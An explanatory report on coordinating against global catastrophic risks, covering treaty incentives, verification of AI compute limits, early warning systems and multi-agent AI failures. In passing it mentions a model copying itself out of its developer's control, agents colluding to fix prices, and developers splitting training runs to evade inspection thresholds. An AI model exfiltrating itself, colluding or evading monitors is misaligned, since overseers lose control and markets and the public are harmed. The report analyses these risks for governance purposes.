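International agreements have sometimes solved these problems by changing what each state gains from joining. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that such restrictions turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. If countries would lose more from the trade restrictions than they would gain by free riding, each wants to join as long as it expects the others to join.

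Suppose a country gains 3 by staying outside a treaty but would lose 10 if all its trading partners joined and refused to sell to it. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of its trade, the country does better outside the treaty until that share reaches 30 per cent. Above that, it does better by joining, and each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join. The Protocol's drafters ensured a large initial membership by delaying its entry into force until countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined.

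The treaty also helped countries that were reluctant because they were poor. Under an amendment agreed in 1990, richer countries finance a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Such payments also suit weakest-link problems when the weakest actor is willing but unable to act. Smallpox eradication, which Resources describes as perhaps the greatest global public good ever provided, required every affected country to stop the disease. Rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones, because they could stop vaccinating their own people once the disease was gone.

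In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol bans, had been rising for several years. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions have since fallen. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of cheating because the damage depends on total emissions, and scientists could detect the cheating from the air without entering a factory. A secret laboratory working on a pathogen could cause a catastrophe without years of cheating, and scientists could not detect its work from the air.

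The treaty's methods are hard to apply to climate change. The banned chemicals were a small part of the economy, whereas almost every industry uses fossil fuels. A broad trade restriction would also hurt the countries imposing it, so they might not enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that climate change is harder, but expect changing incentives to work better than relying only on fear of crossing a threshold. They also recommend technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them, which is how the MARPOL treaty reduced oil discharges from tankers.

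For engineered pathogens, trade penalties are still weaker, since someone who wants to use a pathogen does not need to sell it. Advanced AI is closer to the ozone case in one respect. Its developers need specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so a country could be penalised by cutting off its supply. But the United States and China would both have to take part, and each would have to believe the other was complying.

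### Checking an AI agreement

Computing power is the most promising thing to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, points out that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have much of it. But a dangerous training run may need fewer chips every year, which is also a problem for the draft treaty on superintelligence.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which checks would fail first as that happens. They analyze technical feasibility but not legal or political obstacles.

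| Task | Main methods | Effect of needing fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep known sites within the rules | Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network use, shutdown | Still works, at higher cost |
| Track new chips | Monitoring the few companies that make chips and chip-making machines | Still works until secret factories become practical |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, power records, sales records, informants | Fails first |

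The research group Epoch AI has tried to catalogue the world's leading AI data centres from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located only 15 per cent of about 20 million advanced chips, although it traced nearly 16 million to an owner. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could certainly find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

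Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In about 12 days, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues by reaching its limit of 10²⁴ operations. Most existing proposals concentrate on monitoring sites that inspectors already know about, which is easier than finding hidden ones.

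An agreement reached soon would probably have to rely at first on human inspectors rather than new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are ready to use now, though they need a lot of staff and cannot monitor continuously. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report on verification. That report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), found that many of the ideal technical methods did not yet exist, but that access to data centres could often substitute for them.

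This scale has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish centre for research on nuclear disarmament. The Centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a new compliance model, probably a mixture of existing ones.

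China objects to giving outsiders access to model weights, a political obstacle that better technology might reduce. The American law and security publication Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result was correct, without revealing the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world instead of every chip inside. The record would provide evidence of how the centre's computers had been used, but the method would not help find undeclared computers.

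*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre, trusted by both sides, to check the results. It finds the prospects much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed inspection would face severe political resistance.

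No system will catch everything, so governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would require. According to War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, each side based its number on a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty rather than a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections.

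How much doubt about compliance is acceptable depends on whether safety comes from the actors' combined effort or can be undone by any one of them. A climate treaty keeps most of its benefit if inspectors miss 5 per cent of a country's emissions. But if inspectors have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten secret weapons laboratories, their chance of finding all ten is only about 60 per cent, and one missed laboratory may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

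### Which risks need a common rule

Independent actors are well suited to dangers that a single successful effort can avert. Several countries can each work on deflecting an asteroid or developing a vaccine, and if they use different methods, one flaw is less likely to defeat every attempt. They need to share information and agree on who will act, so that they don't all wait for one another, but they don't need an authority over them.

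Independent actors can also begin to reduce climate change and other risks that depend on everyone's total effort, especially where cutting the risk saves money locally. Their separate efforts are unlikely to be enough when the remaining cuts are expensive and nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe lies. States then need common rules on trade, technical standards and payments to reward those who contribute. A few states can safely stay out of these arrangements if they are small.

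The case for a central rule is strongest when one actor could cause the catastrophe. Every actor with that capability must meet the same minimum standard, and inspectors must be able to enter any site where someone might be breaking it. This does not necessarily require the global authority that Bostrom considers. Each member of the Montreal Protocol enforced the treaty's trade restrictions at its own border, and nuclear inspectors' remit covers only particular materials. A common rule can also be narrower when few actors have the capability, which is a strong reason to control specialised chips or dangerous biological materials before they spread.

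Even a well-enforced rule would leave some risk. If each of 200 actors failed on average once in 1,000 years, the chance of at least one failure would be 18 per cent a year. Governments would therefore also need defences that keep one failure from becoming a global catastrophe, such as rapid vaccine production. The common rule for engineered pathogens, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections, which would be its most important part.

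## Can a distributed system see danger and act in time?

Defences such as rapid vaccine production help only if they start early enough. Someone has to detect the danger, the parties have to agree on what the evidence means, and the evidence has to cross a threshold they set beforehand. Someone then needs the authority to act, and the response has to work. When nobody controls the whole system, different organisations are usually responsible for different steps.

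Detection tends to fail because nobody pays for the instruments, or because the people who see the danger have a reason to hide it. Assessment fails when experts cannot compare their data. A threshold is of little use if governments reopen the debate over it once the evidence has crossed it. The body that receives the warning often lacks the authority to do more than give advice, and a response can fail because it was planned for a different danger. If each of the five links works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time.

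### The asteroid alert of 2025

The chain works best for asteroids. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile reported the asteroid 2024 YR4. Observatories around the world sent in further sightings, and three computing centres used them to calculate the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The centres compared their results and looked for the causes of any differences, according to the *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025) of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN). IAWN, a collaboration of astronomers that the UN recommended, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact.

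IAWN sent its warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), to the UN's space office and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies coordinate their advice on deflecting asteroids. IAWN estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The UN office then informed every member state. Romana Kofler, an official there, recalls in *Near Earth Asteroids* that the office had never had to do this before.

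| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | Estimate passes the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues the warning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Estimate peaks |
| 21 February | Below 1% | Estimate falls back under the threshold |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear the next day |

Better observations, not a mistake by the astronomers, caused the rise and sudden fall recorded in IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. IAWN had prepared governments for this by saying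 in its first warning that the figure might reach a few tens of per cent but would more likely fall below 1 per cent.

At a 1 per cent chance of impact, IAWN only had to notify governments. It would have notified them again at 10 per cent, the agreed level for starting preparations on the ground. SMPAG considers acting when the chance is above 1 per cent and the asteroid is more than 50 metres wide. *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records SMPAG's conclusion that immediate action would be premature.

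The alert therefore tested the early links well but barely tested the later ones. No government had to decide whether to launch a mission or who would pay for it. Astronomers also discovered the asteroid only after its closest approach that December, so if it had been on a collision course then, the warning might have come too late. They expected to lose sight of it from April 2025 until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 5 per cent in April, governments might have had to start building a spacecraft without new data, or wait and lose three of the seven and a half years they had left.

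### Signs that a system is losing stability

Astronomers can calculate an orbit from well-understood physics, but researchers can't predict the behavior of a rainforest or an ocean current that way, so they look for statistical signs that the system is becoming unstable. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. A marble in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble takes longer to return and wanders further.

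In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains after one time step, and a new random shock is then added:

next value = *a* × present value + shock.

The correlation between successive measurements, called autocorrelation, equals *a*. The variance, which measures how spread out the values are, equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*².

| Fraction remaining (*a*) | Steps until half the disturbance is gone | Variance, relative to that of the shocks |
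|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |

If autocorrelation and variance are both rising, *a* may be approaching one, the point at which disturbances stop dying away. Researchers have reported these signals in the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that these studies assume a particular kind of tipping point, which the real systems may not have.

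Some shifts happen without this warning. A large shock can knock a stable system into a different state, as a hard enough push sends the marble out of even a steep bowl. A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even if it would have survived the same change made slowly. Lohmann thinks this could happen to the AMOC, because greenhouse gas levels are rising quickly compared with how fast the deep ocean adjusts. Even when slowing down does occur, it may become visible only very close to the tipping point in systems with many interacting variables, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

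False alarms are also common. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that changes in background noise can look like slowing down, and that milder transitions can produce warnings without a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo a critical transition.

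### Studying only the collapses

Researchers have often tested warning signals on historical collapses, which biases the results. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

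This happens because a population falls past the critical size only after an unusually quick run of losses. Each measurement in such a run is similar to the ones just before and after it and far from the average, which raises both indicators. A researcher with records only of the collapses would conclude that the signals had detected growing instability when there was none. To find out how often a signal is right, researchers also need records of systems that did not collapse.

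*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested these signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had processed the data in the way most favorable to them. Combining information from several kinds of plankton helped slightly.

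Researchers can learn from past transitions in lakes, but nobody has measured an AMOC collapse as it happened, so the first real test of a warning method would be an actual collapse. Critical slowing down is a good reason to look more closely at a system, but the evidence is too weak for it to trigger an expensive response by itself.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Measurements of human activity are subject to Goodhart's law, whereas an asteroid's orbit does not depend on who is watching it. If other countries ban travel from any country that reports a new disease, a health ministry has a reason to test fewer people. If the share of cases it detects halves each time infections double, the reported count stays flat as the epidemic grows and never reaches the threshold for an alarm.

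Fixed limits cause a similar problem. If regulators inspect every AI training run above a certain size, a developer can split a large run into several smaller ones that look unrelated.

It therefore helps to have at least one indicator that the monitored party does not produce. Virus levels in sewage reveal infections among people who never took a test, and air samples revealed the CFC-11 cheating. Several indicators are also harder to manipulate than one, particularly if different organisations collect them.

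### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even when a detector is accurate and its results are reported truthfully, most of its alarms about a rare event will be false. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A detector warns of 90 per cent of catastrophes, but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Over 100,000 years, there would on average be 100 catastrophes, and the detector would warn of 90 of them. It would also give 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 years. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, would be correct.

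Requiring several detectors to agree makes an alarm more believable but causes the system to miss more catastrophes. The table assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Detectors that must all give an alarm | Catastrophes caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 85% |

The improvement is smaller if the detectors share data or software. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, proposes measuring this trade-off before relying on any warning signal. They found that simple statistics such as variance can be unreliable even under ideal conditions.

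An alarm that is right 1.8 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on, because the danger is about 18 times more likely than usual when it sounds. A precaution that would certainly prevent the loss is worth taking if it costs less than 1.8 per cent of that loss. For a global catastrophe, calling experts to a meeting or preparing a vaccine factory costs far less than that. But people may start to ignore alarms after many false ones. A body that monitored ten independent dangers with detectors like this one would have at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of years.

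Automatic responses should therefore cause little disruption, be brief and be easy to reverse, like the pauses that circuit breakers impose on AI agents. Actions that do lasting damage should wait for independent evidence and a human decision. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. If the system had retaliated automatically, it would have started a nuclear war.

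### Why ocean currents have no such alarm

Mineur and colleagues point out that the AMOC has no equivalent of the asteroid trigger. This is partly because of political neglect, but the AMOC is also a harder problem at every stage.

| | Asteroid | AMOC collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | New positions within days | Main measurements arrive about two years late |
| Assessment | Centres calculate a probability from known physics | Models disagree on whether and when it could happen |
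| Threshold | 1% for a warning, 10% for planning on the ground | None |
| Authority | UN office informs states, and space agencies give advice | No body has clear responsibility |
| Response | One capable country could launch a mission | Many countries must cut emissions long beforehand |

The delay arises because the most important instruments hang from cables moored to the sea floor, and ships collect their data only every couple of years. *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure* (Gunnarsson, Chafik and colleagues, 2026) rates the funding of two of the main sets of moorings as critical. One set, in the far North Atlantic, depends on five countries, and losing any one country's contribution could end the measurements. The United States pays for about half of it through competitive research grants. A single Dutch scientist has kept the Netherlands' part going for 12 years by winning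 successive grants. This kind of monitoring is a weakest-link problem, although any of these governments could solve it cheaply.

More money would not produce a reliable figure like the 1 per cent for asteroids. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) found that different measurements in a simplified model of the AMOC gave different trends, making it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when. The tipping point may also pass unnoticed. ArcticToday's *Iceland's Climate Council warns government to act now on Atlantic current collapse* reports the council's concern that the AMOC could cross that point well before it collapses. An alarm raised only on clear evidence of collapse would then come too late to prevent it, though it could still give farmers and energy companies time to prepare.

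*Gaming Overshoot* (Laybourn, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which security experts, policymakers and aid workers responded to an imagined worst case. It was unclear which institution was responsible for a risk of this kind, and participants struggled to think of actions large enough to prevent a shutdown of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). But they found many measures that would be worthwhile whether or not the AMOC collapsed.

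A Nordic report from February 2026 called for building a warning system into policymaking (Finnish Meteorological Institute, *Nordic report on the impacts of AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation*, 2026). Such a system could sensibly trigger modest steps, such as a review of food and energy plans when several independent measurements show the AMOC weakening. Emissions cuts should not wait for a warning, because they have to come before any warning that scientists could trust.

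### COVID-19 and the reforms that followed

An epidemic leaves much less time. If infections double every four days, an eight-day delay makes an outbreak four times larger, and a four-week delay makes it 128 times larger.

The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a public notice by the city's health authorities. Local officials had been slow to share what they knew, and police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Under the International Health Regulations, the organisation's director-general could declare an international emergency after consulting an expert committee. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. The director-general declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases outside China.

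The independent panel that later reviewed the response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It was more critical of what came next, and called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen. The declaration obliged them to do very little, since the organisation's advice is not binding.

Many of their plans were also for the wrong disease. Boyd and Wilson (2021) report in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that New Zealand had prepared for influenza and had not considered closing its border or running quarantine facilities, which turned out to be its most effective measures. Experts had warned about coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Planners already knew about the danger and had left it out, so better detection would not have helped much.

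Member states have since amended the regulations, with effect from September 2025 for those that accepted the changes. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the director-general can declare when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, without waiting until it has done so. They add little authority, as the organisation still cannot enter a country without consent or order a government to act. The United States rejected the amendments and left the organisation in January 2026. A separate Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, will not bind any country until 60 have ratified it, and ratification cannot begin until countries agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines.

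In 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a broader remedy, an "emergency platform" of procedures for quickly bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others when a crisis spread across several sectors. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, states asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within its existing powers. The platform might have saved officials days of working out whom to contact, but it would not have given anyone the power to overrule a government that preferred to wait.

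### AI incidents and machine speed

Leading AI developers have internal thresholds but no common plan for responding to a failure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that company safety policies concentrate on preventing harm by testing models and withholding those that lack the required safeguards. They do not set out what a cloud provider, a regulator or a rival developer should do if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control without becoming any more capable. Each organisation would then have to decide how serious this was without knowing what the others intended to do.

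Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a common set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and participants could lose a deposit if they failed to act as promised. The proposal draws on experience with nuclear accidents and pandemics, and nobody has tested it for AI. Mengesha warns that organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. Regular drills would expose some of these. Even with a registry, participants would not know where the danger begins, and uncertainty about this ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

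Organizations that plan together need to share information about failures. At the Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026, the scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked for incident reporting or notification systems. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, which had suffered a cyberattack involving an AI agent, wanted companies to be required to share full records of what such agents did.

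Agreement among competitors is encouraging, but whether the reports are useful will depend on how the reporting system is designed. If regulators or customers judge companies by how many incidents they report, companies that report honestly will look more dangerous than those that don't. American aviation reduces this problem by giving people who report their own mistakes limited protection from penalties. A reporting system for AI incidents could offer similar protection for prompt reports, and punish concealing an incident much more harshly than the incident itself.

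Reports help people prepare for the next failure, but may be too slow to stop one in progress. An agent that takes ten actions a second will take 6,000 in the ten minutes a manager might need to answer a call. Reviewing every suspicious action would also take too many people. If agents take a million actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it will produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. People therefore have to set limits in advance, let software pause an agent that crosses them, and spend their time on the few cases where a pause would do harm or would not be enough.

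This arrangement works when one operator can pause all the agents involved. Rival armed forces have no such operator. Mineur and colleagues report that diplomacy has lagged behind the use of AI in military command. If one side's software treats the other's precautions as preparations for an attack, the two systems could escalate before either government understood what had happened. A pause is also harder to accept when waiting might mean losing the weapons needed to respond. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can verify how the other's warning and command systems work.

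## Do AI agents make coordination safer or add failures of their own?

Companies and governments will probably give AI agents more coordination work whether or not it makes the world safer. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person.

The hopeful view is that AI agents' speed could help everyone. An agent can read disease reports in dozens of languages around the clock, and a group of agents could compare thousands of deals while human delegates exchange drafts. AI systems can also work out what a divided group agrees on. Researchers have tested whether people cooperate better when software acts for them or mediates between them, with some encouraging results.

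### Delegating a game of shared risk

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used Milinski and colleagues' game with groups of six players. A group that missed its target had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

In some groups, people played for themselves. In others, each person chose one of five simple programs at the start and could not intervene afterwards. Three of the programs each paid a fixed amount every round. Another paid only if the other players had together paid at least 10 in the previous round, and the last only if they had paid 10 or less. The programs had letters instead of names, so people could not tell from the labels which was fairest. In further groups, people set a program's rules themselves, or three people played alongside three programs that players in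 successful groups had designed.

| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people designed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation works as a commitment, because someone who has to choose a strategy at the start cannot abandon it in anger when another player pays nothing. The evidence is thin. Of the 23 groups that delegated, 20 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that did not. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in six.

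Delegation also made the players' final earnings more unequal, and most people said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought that humans had paid more than the programs, although the programs had paid very slightly more. In a real agreement, a government that wrongly believes the other side's software is cheating may stop cooperating.

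A larger experiment was less favourable to delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four with a target of 80. The chance of loss was 50 per cent, which made contributing a fair share and contributing nothing worth the same on average. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with only about half of those that delegated. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, delegation made no significant difference to success.

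The delegating groups were no less generous, but their totals varied more widely around the target, because people playing for themselves could adjust in every round while programs had to follow rules written in advance. A group whose total is as likely to fall below the target as above it will fail half the time, even if its average is exactly right. But delegation seemed to help people recover from failure. In a surprise second game, people whose programs had failed raised their contributions, whereas groups that had played for themselves and failed contributed less than those that had succeeded.

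These results suggest that an agreement carried out by software should set its target well above the minimum, since a small overpayment costs much less than a narrow miss. They apply less to today's AI agents, which are far more flexible than the fixed rules in these experiments. A language model could adjust its payments as people do, but it would then lose some of the commitment that made delegation attractive.

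### AI as a mediator

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts a set of statements, perhaps 32, that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treats these predicted rankings as votes. The members see the winning statement, criticise it and receive a revised version.

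DeepMind researchers tested the system on 5,734 UK residents in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The preference is modest, but the system needed only seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at DeepMind, add that after the round of criticism the system tended to give minorities more weight than their share of the group. A great power negotiating over its own security might be less willing to accept this than citizens discussing the voting age.

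AI mediators could in principle combine thousands of opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that human attention then becomes the limit, since participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Critics also question whether a mediator should aim for consensus. This objection has some force for catastrophic risk, where a statement vague enough for everyone to accept may hide the disagreement that matters.

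Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation in a more heated setting. Each of 164 people played an online seller arguing about a basketball jersey with a buyer played by a language model. In the scenario, the two had already posted bad reviews of each other. The disputes had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator or a mediator based on GPT-5. The AI mediators were significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested trade-offs more often. The evidence that they helped the two sides reach a better deal was only marginally significant.

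The comparison was with novices, and an experienced diplomat would be a much harder test. Every mediator could also see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology. Governments try hard to hide such priorities from each other, so to get similar help they would have to trust an AI mediator, and the company that runs it, with some of their most sensitive information.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

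Hammond and colleagues describe three ways a group of AI agents can fail. Agents miscoordinate when they fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. They come into conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate. They collude when they cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion could all occur in an electricity grid. Miscoordination could occur if a large power station fails and two agents, each unaware of the other, both bring in enough reserve power to cover the whole loss. The surplus could then damage the grid again. Conflict could arise in a winter shortage if each region's agent holds back power for its own customers and a region that needed only a little help loses power. Power companies' agents could collude by learning that prices stay high when they all sell less, much as the AI sellers in Bracale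 Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market often did without exchanging messages.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a similar scenario, in which trading agents follow one another and make electricity prices swing sharply. The scenario shows how such failures could develop, but not how likely they are.

A remedy for one failure can make another worse. If the two agents restoring the balance could exchange messages, they could divide the work, but the same channel would make it easier for power companies' agents to fix prices. Even if every agent obeyed its owner perfectly, the conflict over scarce power would remain because the owners disagree. Like Pierucci and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues therefore think that making each agent safe separately is not enough, and they want developers to test agents together.

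### When copies of one model fail together

A developer can copy a trained model cheaply, so thousands of organisations may come to rely on the same one. This creates a risk of correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, data or supplier. Copies of a model have the same knowledge gaps, so an unfamiliar situation that misleads one will probably mislead the others. An attack that works on one is likely to work on the rest, and a faulty update can reach all of them within hours. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

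Correlation also weakens the usual defence against error, which is to have several systems check the same thing. Suppose each AI checker misses a fatal flaw in a plan 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, *n* checkers all miss it with probability 0.1ⁿ. Now suppose that with probability *s* they all reach the same verdict, because they share a model or data, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance that all of them miss the flaw is then

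0.1*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1ⁿ.

| Checkers | Independent (*s* = 0) | Some correlation (*s* = 0.2) | Strong correlation (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | one in 10 billion | 2.0% | 5.0% |

If *s* is 0.2, even a thousand checkers would miss the flaw 2 per cent of the time, twice as often as two independent checkers would. Extra copies soon stop helping, just as extra research teams did not help when they all used the same badly calibrated satellite.

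Standardising on one model can raise systemic risk even when that model is the best available. Suppose 100 cities use AI to run their power supply, each with a different model that fails on 1 per cent of days. On average, one city has a failure each day. If the failures are independent, ten or more cities will fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years. Suppose the cities all switch to a new model that fails on only 0.1 per cent of days, but fails everywhere at once. The average number of failures falls by 90 per cent, but all 100 cities lose power together about once every three years.

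The example is an extreme case, because local conditions differ and real copies would not always fail together. It also assumes that a country can cope with a few blackouts but not with a hundred. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as in the earlier laboratory example, the shared model would be safer because it fails on fewer days.

Buying models from several developers would help, but less so if the models were trained on similar text or run on the same cloud service. A regulator could give the candidate models the same difficult cases and count how often they make the same mistake. The best second checker might be a model that has a worse average score but makes different errors, or in some cases an older method that does not use AI.

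### Simulated fisheries and simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can manage a shared resource. The most widely used test is GovSim, a game that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which language models play fishers who share a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, but it collapses if it falls below 5 units. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

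Five agents can safely take 10 units each, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If one of them takes 20 instead, the stock falls to 40 and recovers only to 80. If all five take the same amounts again, it recovers only to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake. The group catches 160 units in total, when it could have caught at least 600.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), all but a small fraction of the models failed to keep the resource going in 2024, mostly because they could not work out the long-term effects of their harvests. More recent models differ widely. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 in a version where the agents govern themselves. Runs averaged 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.2 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but only 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. Every model averaged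 fewer than two surviving agents. Most of the eight are smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Better reasoning does not guarantee better cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could pay to punish those who contributed too little. Reasoning models were more likely to avoid paying for punishment and to leave contributing to others, which made the whole group worse off. An agent that understands the game better may also see more clearly how to profit from others' cooperation.

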